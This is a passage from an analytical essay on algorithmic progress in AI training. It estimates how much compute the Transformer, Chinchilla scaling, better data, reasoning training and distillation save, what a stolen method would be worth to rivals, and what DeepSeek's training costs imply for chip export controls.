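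Because the gains multiply, their shares of the total gain have to be calculated from logarithms. Calculated this way, the two changes whose value grows with scale account for 88% of the total, and the field's other improvements, including all the refinements in the ablation experiments, account for the remaining 12%.

The earlier 22,000× is still about 6.5 times as large as 3,360×. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and many small improvements may explain some of that gap. The unexplained part has grown since an earlier version of the paper, which accounted for 6,930×. Gundlach and colleagues also give that figure in their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

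Gundlach and colleagues may have underestimated the gain from mixture-of-experts models, which save compute by passing each token through only some of the parameters. Such models are hard to train at very small sizes, so the researchers took a constant gain of 2× from other people's papers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers with higher estimates, 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰, and in both the gain keeps growing with compute. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* estimates 3× to 6×, depending on how small a share of the parameters each token uses, and says many comparisons miss part of the benefit because they train these models on too little text. If the gain was 7× at the scale of the 2023 estimate, the total would rise to about 12,000×, and an even larger share of it would depend on scale.

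Forethought also calculated how much slower progress would have been without the growth in compute. Using figures from the paper's first version, it put the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 at 21,400× for runs that grew as they actually did, and at 155× for runs that stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that fixed size, the compute requirement would have halved about every 13 months instead of about every 7. Almost all of the 155× gain came from the Transformer, so a developer who already had the Transformer and never trained with more than 10¹⁸ FLOP would have seen very little improvement.

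### Progress compared with what?

Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with the same methods, but with a budget that grows as budgets for notable models have grown. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the model's gain over an LSTM would rise by 63% a year, even though its methods never improved. Its gain over an ordinary Transformer would stay at 2×.

A yearly rate of progress therefore means little unless we know which older method it is measured against. It also doesn't measure the number of new discoveries, since some of the 3× a year in the 2024 study may come from methods that were already public and save more compute as training runs grow.

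A rival's gain from stealing training methods should be measured against what it already knows. The Transformer has been public since 2017, so nobody can gain 352× by stealing it. On these figures, a developer still using the original Transformer and Kaplan's rule in 2023 would have needed about ten times as much compute as one using every later improvement on the list (3.7 × 2.6). Spread over six years, that is a little under 1.5× a year. At that rate, a developer two years behind needs roughly twice as much compute to match the leader, compared with nine times as much at 3× a year. The 1.5× rate applies to runs of around 10²² FLOP and would be higher for larger ones, where Chinchilla's rule saves more. It also leaves out improvements in data and post-training, which could raise it a good deal.

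### How far to trust the extrapolation

The curves fit the small models closely, with an error of at most 0.001 on each exponent, but it is an assumption that they stay straight far beyond the scale of the experiments. Ho objected that an earlier version of the paper was "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude, from runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP or less to runs of 10²³. The way savings depend on scale could be different in larger runs.

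Small errors in the slopes also change the result greatly over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by varying the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain for 2023 then ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The Transformer and Chinchilla's rule accounted for most of the gain throughout that range, so the finding that a few changes dominate is much better supported than the figure of 3,360×.

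The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. The researchers first followed a standard recipe that included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to keep it from memorising its data. Turning dropout off improved a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that changing other settings might narrow the gap further or even change the slope. Researchers have spent years learning how best to enlarge Transformers, but hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs.

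Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether a model's design changes its scaling slope. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs on speech. Bansal and colleagues compared several designs in 2022, including an LSTM-Transformer hybrid, and found that they benefited from extra data at about the same rate.

The experiments also leave out data and post-training, and the estimate stops at 2023. Ho notes that models improved over the year before his February 2026 essay, although training compute grew little. Methods whose benefits appear only in larger runs can't explain that improvement. Forethought thinks it likely that reinforcement learning depends on scale too, because training can reinforce a model's successes only if it sometimes succeeds, and small models may almost never do so. But nobody has measured how the gain from reinforcement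 learning varies with compute.

### Did developers find what they were looking for?

If the best methods need ever larger runs, then progress in methods should slow down when compute stops growing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out an extreme version of this. In the usual model, capability is simply effective compute:

capability = A × T

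where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. Their alternative is

capability = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T, so better methods raise capability only while A is below T. Once A reaches T, further improvements in methods have no effect until the developer gets more compute.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past methods have favoured large runs, but they give a different reason. Developers were expanding their runs quickly, so they looked for methods that would work in large ones and had little incentive to look for others. If compute had stayed fixed, the same researchers might have looked for ways to get more out of small runs, as academics with few chips already do to some extent.

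One number in their paper supports this reply. They report that the time needed to train a modest-sized model to GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. That is much faster than one would expect if new methods had hardly helped small runs. However, they give no source for the figure, and training time also falls when software uses the same chips more fully.

If Cunningham and colleagues are right, a country short of chips need not progress slowly. Its researchers have a strong reason to look for methods suited to small runs, and might find some that developers with more chips have overlooked.

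### What a stolen method is worth to a thief with few chips

Chinchilla's rule would have been a very compact secret, since it is only advice on how to split a compute budget between model size and training data. A rival that learned it in 2021, before publication, and had enough chips for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could have got results that would otherwise have required 18 times as many chips. With only enough chips for 10¹⁹ FLOP, it would have gained almost nothing. Gundlach and colleagues similarly think that published methods have helped large developers more than small ones.

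The poorer rival might also have discarded the secret method. A sensible engineer tries a new method on a small model first, and this one would have shown no benefit there. To recognise its value, the rival would have needed either enough chips to run larger tests or the results of someone else's large tests. A developer's records of its large experiments may therefore be worth guarding as closely as its methods, because a thief could use them to identify methods that look unhelpful in small tests but work in large training runs.

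Small tests can also overstate a method's value. Forethought cites the paper *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that removing poor text from the training data helps in small runs but becomes less useful as compute grows, until it's better not to filter at all. A thief who tested filtering on a small model would overestimate how much it helps in a large run.

Better methods still help small developers. A refinement that saves 1.87× at every scale cuts a university's compute needs by the same proportion as OpenAI's. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) summarises an analysis by Mertens, Thompson and Fischl-Lanzoni of 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025. Scale alone explained 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance at the frontier, and proprietary techniques mattered more away from it. This result and the LSTM findings can both be true, because the LSTM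 experiments measured how much compute a method saves, not why models differ in performance. A developer that can't afford a larger run has to compete on methods, even if each method would save more in a larger run.

A rival with plenty of chips would gain the most from a stolen method, but it is also the most likely to find the method on its own. Forethought argues that larger runs make such methods easier to notice. In its example, if nobody had yet discovered the Transformer, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by so much at today's scale that its discoverers could hardly miss it. Forethought was writing about attempts to hold back research while compute keeps growing, but the argument applies equally to secrecy. A leader can hide a method from a rival with a similar number of chips only until the rival finds it in its own experiments.

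## How much of the saving comes from data and post-training

In the experiments with LSTMs and Transformers, every model was trained on the same text and none was post-trained. A developer's most valuable secret may be something these experiments didn't test, such as a way of filtering web pages, a collection of expert-written answers, or a setup for reinforcement learning. These save different amounts of compute, and some are much easier to copy than others.

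### Old and new methods on old and new text

Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI developer Zyphra, argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. He compares Meta's Llama 2 with Qwen3, a later model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He thinks the two have practically the same design and training setup, and that Qwen3 does far better because Alibaba trained it on more text, much of it generated to resemble benchmark tasks.

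In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho calls this the best argument he knows for the importance of data. He adds that Surge AI, which sells human-made training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. This spending shows that developers value data, but it doesn't show how much compute the data saves them.

Millidge suggested settling the question by training old and new designs on old and new datasets with the same compute, and he expected the datasets to matter more. In September 2026, Patel and Han published a similar experiment on the website of Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one openly published model recipe and one public text collection. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users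 had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, was filtered much more carefully from far larger scrapes of the web.

Patel and Han trained models with five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, looking for the best model size at each budget. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because comparing errors on one fixed text would have favoured models trained on similar text. To measure the gain from a newer recipe or dataset, they looked for the smallest budget at which it matched the older one's score at a given budget.

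At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, or 1.51× per year. Six years of improvements in model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7, or 1.24× per year.

Patel and Han describe improvements in the recipe and the data as mostly independent. At a single budget, adding one effect for the recipe and one for the data explained 88% of the variation in scores. But their compute figures suggest a large overlap. Replacing both gave a saving of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years, while multiplying the separate savings from data (12.0×) and the recipe (3.7×) gives 44×. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a developer that already had the 2025 data would have gained only about 1.25× by adding the 2025 recipe. The estimates are too noisy for that number to be exact, but a rival that stole the recipe could easily gain less than it expected.

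The largest of these runs used a hundred-thousandth of the compute in a 10²⁴ FLOP run, and Patel and Han think data quality may matter less in larger models. Poor text crowds out good text in a small model because its capacity is limited, but a large model may be able to absorb nearly everything. Filtering also shrinks the dataset, so a developer that filters hard may have to train on the same pages dozens of times, which works worse than using more text of lower average quality. This is consistent with *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*.

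The experiment probably also understates the benefit of model recipes. Patel and Han say the main contribution of model research was to make large runs possible. As models and clusters grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out, and chips can sit idle waiting for data. Methods that prevent these problems bring little benefit in runs too small to have them.

They did not study synthetic data (text that models generate for training) or new data from human experts. Most of their collections are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and choosing more carefully from the same archive can bring only limited gains.

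### What a speed contest shows with the data fixed

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest, running since 2024, to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. In the main event, entrants train a model with about 124 million parameters on a dataset called FineWeb until its loss falls to 3.28. Because the data and the target stay the same, faster times have to come from better methods or better use of the chips. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach, who also led the LSTM experiments, used the contest's records to estimate how fast methods improve.

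He found that compute efficiency at this scale improved about 1.6× a year between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 30-fold. Since the contest began, nearly all of the time saved has come from doing fewer operations. He estimated, with the help of AI models, that using the chips more fully contributed only about 1.1×.

The rate is higher than the 1.24× a year that Patel and Han found for model recipes. Their recipes were general-purpose, and they tuned few settings, while speedrun entrants tune everything for one model size and one target. The contest's founder expects some of the winning tricks not to work in larger models. But Gundlach found similar gains in models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, so most of the tricks seem to keep working when model size increases at least tenfold.

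Gundlach estimates that also counting improvements in data would raise the total from about 30-fold to 300-fold, or around 2.2× a year. But he doubts that better text explains most of the difference. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, says the company trained the largest GPT-2 model on 100 billion tokens. He matched its score on the HellaSwag benchmark with fewer than 30 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a newer collection of educational web pages. Better data seems to have cut the number of tokens needed by a factor of three or four.

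However, OpenAI's 100 billion tokens were probably about 10 billion tokens repeated ten times. Karpathy used each page once and divided his compute better between model size and text. OpenAI could have avoided much of the waste by collecting more text of the same quality. Gundlach concludes that "it is not the data, but how you use it", and he suspects that improving the text without adding more of it saved only 2× to 4×.

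Repetition can't explain much of the 12.0× that Patel and Han found. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs roughly 6 to 7 billion tokens by Chinchilla's rule, and OpenWebText has about 9 billion, so their training runs probably repeated little of it. Their choice of tests may explain more. The Pile, a 2020s collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han's explanation is that patents and code don't help a model answer the test questions, which are in ordinary English prose. A developer who wanted a programming model would have ranked the two collections differently.

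Studies that measure loss may miss part of the benefit of better data. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes training one-billion-parameter models on text of low, medium and high quality. Better text substantially improved benchmark results, but the medium-quality text produced the lowest loss. The models repeated the same billion tokens 96 times, far more than is normal, so the mismatch between loss and benchmarks may be smaller in practice. Such a mismatch would still help explain why Patel and Han, who used benchmarks, credit data with so much more than Gundlach does. Gundlach himself finds the case for data stronger on specialised tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

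### Five things called algorithmic progress

Some of the disagreement comes from the term "algorithmic progress". In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) splits what people call by that name into five categories.

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's view of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| The core learning algorithm | The Transformer; better rules for adjusting weights | Probably under 10× since 2018, beyond a well-tuned Transformer |
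| Handling long texts | Methods that use less memory | Important, but he has no figure |
| Fitting software to the hardware | FlashAttention; lower-precision arithmetic | Perhaps 3× to 20× for one setup, then a ceiling |
| Data | Expert answers; text from stronger models; filtering | Important, but hard to put a general figure on |
| New kinds of training and use | Reinforcement learning; image input; tools | He does not count these as efficiency |

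Byrnes suspects that Amodei's estimate of 4× a year counts some gains twice. Suppose a developer buys more chips, and because they are hard to connect, the share of their computing power it can use falls from 60% to 40%. If its engineers bring the share back to 60%, the developer may record a 1.5× improvement in methods, even though it has already counted the new chips at full value as extra compute.

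Byrnes tried applying his categories to nanochat, a small model that Karpathy trained for $73 to match GPT-2, which had cost about $43,000 to train. He suggests that this 600-fold saving could consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from the learning algorithm, 2.5× from fitting software to hardware, and 8× from data. He chose these guesses to fit the total, and he says he has no experience training language models. They illustrate how several moderate gains can multiply into a very large one, but they do not independently measure how much data contributed.

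A discussion under his post shows how hard it is to identify a developer's secret from outside. A commenter pointed out that Gopher, a model Google's DeepMind described in 2021, needed roughly a tenth of the compute of two open model families from 2023 to reach the same HellaSwag scores. Byrnes replied that better data could be the reason, since Gopher's training set had about 20 times as much text from books, presumably from Google's private collection of scans. Undisclosed training methods could also explain it. A rival that stole DeepMind's code might still have needed the books, and an archive of four million books is much harder to leak in conversation than a training trick.

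### What reasoning training was worth

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The company trained it by reinforcement learning, which involved giving it tasks with checkable answers, letting it make many attempts, and adjusting its weights to make successful attempts more likely.

Ho and Berg (2025), in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, estimated how much ordinary pre-training would have been needed for the same improvement. They fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's earlier models and used it to estimate the compute needed to match o1's score. They then divided that figure by the compute for GPT-4o, which they assumed was o1's base model.

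The estimated compute gain from reasoning training was about 9× on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Across several pairs of models and three science and mathematics benchmarks, it was around 10×, with estimates ranging from 1× to 100×. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute. By this measure, it may have produced a larger gain than the Transformer, at least on these benchmarks.

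Some of the gain came from running the model for longer. With extended thinking on, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens as without it. Ho and Berg compared both versions with the previous model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. If the total gain is 10×, each contributed about 3×, because the two gains multiply. A rival that copied the method would therefore save on training but pay more for every answer.

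That extra cost affects how far the method can go. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compared results for OpenAI's reasoning models and found that 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning gives about the same improvement as letting a model think 100 times as long. Ord expects further increases in reinforcement learning to become impractical soon, so that most later gains will come from longer, more expensive answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that harder tasks cost more to run, but argues that the cost of any given level of capability falls fast.

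### Why post-training has no reliable trend

The 10× gain from early reasoning models is a single case, and nobody knows how often developers find another like it. Estimating a yearly rate would require figures for the post-training compute of many models over several years, which developers rarely publish. Epoch AI lists one yearly estimate, 3×, from Anthropic's safety policy, but Anthropic calls it informal and gives no reasoning for it.

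AI capabilities have improved faster since reasoning models appeared. On Epoch AI's index of benchmark performance, where GPT-5 scores 150, the top score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 among models without reasoning. But developers also used more compute, and the index doesn't separate its effect from that of better methods. Progress may also have sped up only in some areas. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures dominated by programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, but not on a fourth that tested models under tighter constraints.

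A single multiplier also describes reinforcement learning badly. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 GPU-hours, each an hour of work by one chip, on comparing recipes. They found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share the model solves at the start, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling the share approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible improvement, and B controls how steep the curve is. Most changes to the recipe helped models approach the ceiling faster, and a few raised the ceiling.

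One of these was a change in numerical precision. In reinforcement learning, some chips generate the model's attempts while others adjust its weights, and small rounding differences lead them to compute different probabilities for the same word. Computing the final layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Without the change, no amount of compute would have brought that recipe to 0.6, so the change has no finite compute-equivalent gain. It could be written in a few lines and would have been valuable to keep secret, but the Chinese developer MiniMax had already published it.

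Khatri and colleagues also found that some recipes looked better than others with little compute but worse with more. Their best recipe combined existing methods. The early part of a run predicted the rest well, up to 100,000 GPU-hours. A rival with only published papers could therefore assemble a good recipe, but would need a lot of compute to find out which papers to trust.

Research from 2026 suggests that efficiency gains in reinforcement learning are large but vary by setting. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a way to train research agents with 750 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, compared with 9,700 for an earlier system. The new agent needed 6.8 times fewer attempts, which its developers attribute to better questions and grading criteria. The rest of the saving came because each attempt took less GPU time. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) reports a sampling technique that cut the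 number of training steps by a factor of 1.9 for a model with 4 billion parameters, but only 1.4 for one with 32 billion. Unlike the Transformer, this technique helped the smaller model more.

The value of a recipe also depends on the model a developer applies it to. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on records of human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with more pre-training improved faster during reinforcement learning and performed better after the same amount of it. The same pattern appeared in a one-billion-parameter mathematics model. In the smallest chess model compared, the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. A thief with a weak base model would therefore get less from a stolen reinforcement-learning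 recipe than its original owner does.

### What rivals can copy from a model's answers

In *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), Patel cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. He believes competitors catch up so quickly because data drives progress and they can distil it from a public API, the service through which customers' software sends questions to a model. Competitors can't learn a developer's training settings that way.

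This is plausible for some kinds of data. If a developer pays physicists to write careful solutions, its model will write similar solutions for customers, and a competitor can train on them. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* gives the example of ChatGPT. OpenAI spent heavily on people to write and rate answers, but soon after ChatGPT's release other developers were training models on collections of conversations with it.

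But Patel and Han's 12.0× is poor evidence for this explanation, because it came from better selection of web pages, and customers can't see the pages or the filter. A competitor that trains on the model's answers may get some of the benefit, but it won't learn how to select text for its own next model. The experiment left out the kind of data that competitors can copy most easily, such as worked solutions and synthetic text.

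Beren Millidge emphasises data but also thinks distillation has limits. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), he writes that developers mostly use other models' outputs to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. He says the big improvements come afterwards, when the model learns from its own attempts, and that training on another model's answers at that stage is harmful. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, similarly argues that Chinese developers can't afford to use the strongest American models as teachers during reinforcement learning and wouldn't gain much if they did. Both work on models themselves, and Millidge says Zyphra distils too, so they know the practice well but may have reason to play down its importance.

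Followers also copy methods. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes competitors working out and reproducing a leading developer's methods, and finds that the time open models take to catch up has halved with each generation. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 four months after OpenAI's first preview of o1, and Epoch AI's index rates R1 above that preview. OpenAI's lead in reasoning came from its training method, but it didn't last. DeepSeek may also have distilled some of OpenAI's outputs, so this case doesn't show whether copying the method or distillation mattered more.

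A competitor catching up quickly is weak evidence that data was the leader's main advantage. Ho and colleagues' *Rosetta Stone* excludes models known to be distilled and still estimates that compute requirements fell 6× a year. Restricting who can query a model will slow competitors more than guarding the training code if they rely mainly on the model's answers, but it will do less if they mostly reproduce methods. Reinforcement learning also uses data that customers never see, namely the tasks and the software that grades them. A developer can keep its own set private, but a competitor can build similar tasks or buy them from the companies that make them.

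## How much of a lead a better method buys

A competitor that has to build its own reinforcement-learning tasks may end up with an equally good model, but it will take longer. Any other secret method delays rivals in the same way. The length of the delay depends on how large a gain the method gives and how fast everyone is improving.

### From multipliers to months

Suppose two developers have the same number of chips and the same methods, except that one also has a secret with a compute-equivalent gain of M. Its effective compute is then M times its rival's. If the rival's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, it grows by G^t in t years. The rival reaches the leader's present position when G^t equals M, so the lead in years is

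t = ln(M) / ln(G)

G is the yearly growth in training compute multiplied by the yearly improvement in methods. If compute grows 5× a year and methods improve 3× a year, G is 15, and a secret that cuts the compute needed by 10× gives a lead of 0.85 years, or about 10 months. If methods improve 10× a year, which is Ho's best guess, G is 50 and the same secret gives a lead of about 7 months. The table applies the formula to the three multiplier sizes that Amodei describes.

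| Secret | Compute 5×, methods 3× | Compute 5×, methods 10× | Compute 2.5×, methods 3× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 25 days | 17 days | 33 days |
| 2× | 3 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| 10× | 10 months | 7 months | 14 months |

Faster general progress therefore shortens the lead that any one secret gives, but lengthens the lead of a developer whose methods as a whole stay a year ahead. If methods improve 3× a year, that developer has a 3× advantage, which amounts to a lead of 5 months in capability. If they improve 10× a year, the advantage is 10× and the lead is 7 months. Both leads are much shorter than a year because the rival's stock of chips is also growing.

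Benchmark scores allow a rough check that doesn't require an estimate of G. On the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al.), ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units, and the frontier rises by about 0.55 units a year. A secret method that cuts compute needs tenfold is then worth a lead of about 8 months. The 0.39 figure comes from only twelve Llama models, so the agreement with the estimate based on G is encouraging but not strong evidence.

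The formula assumes that the rival keeps up in everything except the secret method. If its chip supply grows more slowly, G is smaller and the rival needs longer to catch up. M must also be measured against the methods the rival already uses. Finally, the formula assumes that the method stays secret. A rival that learns it after two months and then needs three months for a new training run is at most five months behind, however large the gain.

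The formula also treats M as the same at every scale, but Chinchilla's rule cuts compute by a factor of 3.4 for a run that would take 10²² FLOP under the older advice, and by a factor of 18 for one that would take 10²⁴. With G at 15, the rule gives a lead of about 5 months at the smaller scale and 13 at the larger, so a lead based on a method of this kind grows with the size of training runs.

### Is compute still growing fivefold a year?

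Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. Varying the growth rate within that interval changes the 10-month figure by about a month at most. Uncertainty about how fast methods improve matters much more. A 10× secret gives a lead of 12 months at the low end of Ho's range, 2× a year, and 5 months at the high end, 50× a year.

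The 5× figure is an average over several years, and growth may be about to slow. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5× a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6× in 2023. As Epoch AI points out, OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded faster than the world's total supply, and they can't keep doing that once they have a large share of it.

Developers have also been lengthening their training runs by about 1.4× a year. Epoch AI attributes around a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and expects them to reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, in around 2027. If training compute grew by only 2.5× a year, a 10× secret would give a lead of 14 months instead of 10. A general shortage of chips would make secrets more valuable, because rivals couldn't make up for a missing method as quickly by buying more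 hardware.

### When better methods keep the leader ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, distinguishes the access and performance effects and shows how far the access effect can lower the price of a fixed capability. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

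The performance effect, by which the same budget buys a better model, preserves the leader's advantage as long as everyone gets the same improvements and models can still get better in ways that matter. If each tenfold increase in compute keeps adding about the same amount of capability, a developer with ten times its rival's effective compute stays the same distance ahead while both improve. It pulls further ahead if it increases its spending faster than the rival or keeps its new methods private. Pilz and colleagues expected both to happen, and noted that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

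The leader's advantage shrinks when performance approaches a ceiling. Programs could already read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so later gains in efficiency helped mainly those who were still behind. The task can also set the ceiling. A voice-controlled device that only has to understand twenty commands gains nothing from a model that also recognises rare words. If the leader publishes its weights, followers catch up at once without training anything.

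A lead is worth most where the result depends on being better than an opponent. Pilz and colleagues give the example of algorithmic trading, where a tiny speed advantage can win the whole profit. A lead is worth less where the follower only needs to reach a fixed level. If a model of a certain quality could help someone design a biological weapon, a better model may not defend against it, and the lead only gives everyone else some months to prepare.

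### Why developers spend the savings

According to *Trends in AI*, the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5× a year, even though the cost of training a model of fixed capability keeps falling. Amodei explains this with an example: a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. A method with a 2× gain halves all three costs.

The new method also halves the cost of improving the model further. If the pattern continues, going from 60% to 80% costs an extra $900 million with the old method and $450 million with the new one. A developer that had refused to spend the $900 million might well spend the $450 million. If it did, more efficient training would have raised its total spending from $100 million to $500 million. If customers were content with 60%, however, the developer would train that model for $50 million and save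 the other $50 million.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million training run

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, a month later. Many people took these models as evidence that clever methods could replace most of the chips needed for frontier AI.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. In most layers, each token passes through one shared expert and eight chosen from a pool of 256. The chips holding popular experts can get overloaded while others wait. The usual remedy is to penalise uneven use during training, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on a simpler adjustment, described in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Each expert has a number that affects how often it is chosen, and the training software lowers the number when the expert is overloaded and raises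 it when the expert is underused.

DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict beyond the next token, which improved its benchmark results. Another technique, multi-head latent attention, compresses the record of earlier text that a model keeps in memory while it writes. This mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run.

Two further techniques shortened the run without reducing the number of operations. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and time than the usual 16-bit ones. It also wrote scheduling software, called DualPipe, that lets chips calculate while they exchange data. The exchanges were a serious obstacle because DeepSeek trained on Nvidia's H800, which has slower connections between chips than the H100. Epoch AI estimated that communication could easily have taken longer than the whole 55-day run if DeepSeek hadn't found ways to reduce it and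 overlap it with calculation. Even so, the chips achieved only about 23% of their theoretical maximum speed.

The main training pass for DeepSeek-V3 covered 14.8 trillion tokens on 2,048 chips and used 2.664 million GPU-hours. Extending the model to longer texts and post-training it brought the total to 2.788 million, or $5.576 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that turning V3 into R1 took another 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000. About two-thirds of this went on R1-Zero, an intermediate model whose outputs helped to train R1. Before DeepSeek published the $294,000 figure, Epoch AI had estimated the cost at about $1 million from the details of the method, and found no sign that the company was understating its costs.

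These figures cover only the chip time for the successful runs, not staff or experiments. Before training R1, for example, DeepSeek experimented with a 30-billion-parameter model on a separate set of chips. Amodei cites reports, which he couldn't confirm, that the company had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion. If so, V3's training run used about 4% of them. He concludes that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from American developers'.

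Counting operations avoids some of the confusion about cost. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho cites an estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1, including V3, and a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training. If that figure is right, R1 needed a tenth of o1's compute.

R1 and o1 were nearly equal on a 2024 mathematics competition (79.8% and 79.2%) and in competitive programming. But R1 scored 30.1% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, where o1 scored 47.0%, and it also did worse on a test of editing code. DeepSeek reported scores for both models on 11 benchmarks, and o1 did better on six. Epoch AI suspects that o1 was somewhat better overall, since developers tend to publish scores that make their own models look good. Part of the tenfold difference in compute may therefore reflect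 a difference in quality.

### Had the chip controls failed?

Amodei argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's V3 was roughly in line with the existing trend in training costs. He compared it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained seven to ten months before V3 for a few tens of millions of dollars. He assumed that costs fall about 4× a year and that V3's performance trailed the leading American models by the equivalent of about 2× in compute. On those assumptions, V3 should have cost about one-eighth as much as American models developed a year earlier.

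Amodei's figure of eight assumes a full year of falling costs. Over seven to ten months, the same trend gives a fall of 2.2× to 3.2×, or about 4.5× to 6.3× after allowing for the difference in quality. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was about 5.4 times cheaper, which is within that range. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and campaigns for chip controls, and outsiders can't check what Sonnet cost. But Epoch AI reached a similar view from public information, estimating that DeepSeek's methods were about six months behind those of the leading American developers in efficiency. DeepSeek was ahead of Meta, whose Llama 3 70B had used about twice as much compute as V3 and performed worse.

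Investors reacted very differently, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, people suddenly began to say that China had caught up. On this view, the controls had failed or even backfired. John Villasenor, writing for the Brookings Institution, argued that they had backfired. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the AI policy think tank IAPS, quotes his argument that scarcity was pushing Chinese companies to invent ways of training with less computing power. Once China could make its own advanced chips, he wrote, it would have both the chips and the better methods.

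IAPS replies that if a shortage of chips were an advantage, countries would tax chip imports and companies would sell off their hardware, but both are buying as much as they can. This is a good argument against the idea that DeepSeek was better off with fewer chips, but it doesn't address Villasenor's narrower point that shortages affect what engineers work on. DeepSeek's efforts to get around slow connections fit his account well.

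V3 is a poor test of the controls because American rules allowed Nvidia to sell the H800 to China until October 2023. Its success suggests that the first version of the controls, which allowed a chip with slower connections, did not keep a Chinese developer far from the frontier, but it provides little evidence about stricter controls. It also did not reduce leading developers' demand for compute. Less than six months after R1, xAI released Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, more than 100 times as much as R1.

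### Can efficiency make up for a tenfold gap?

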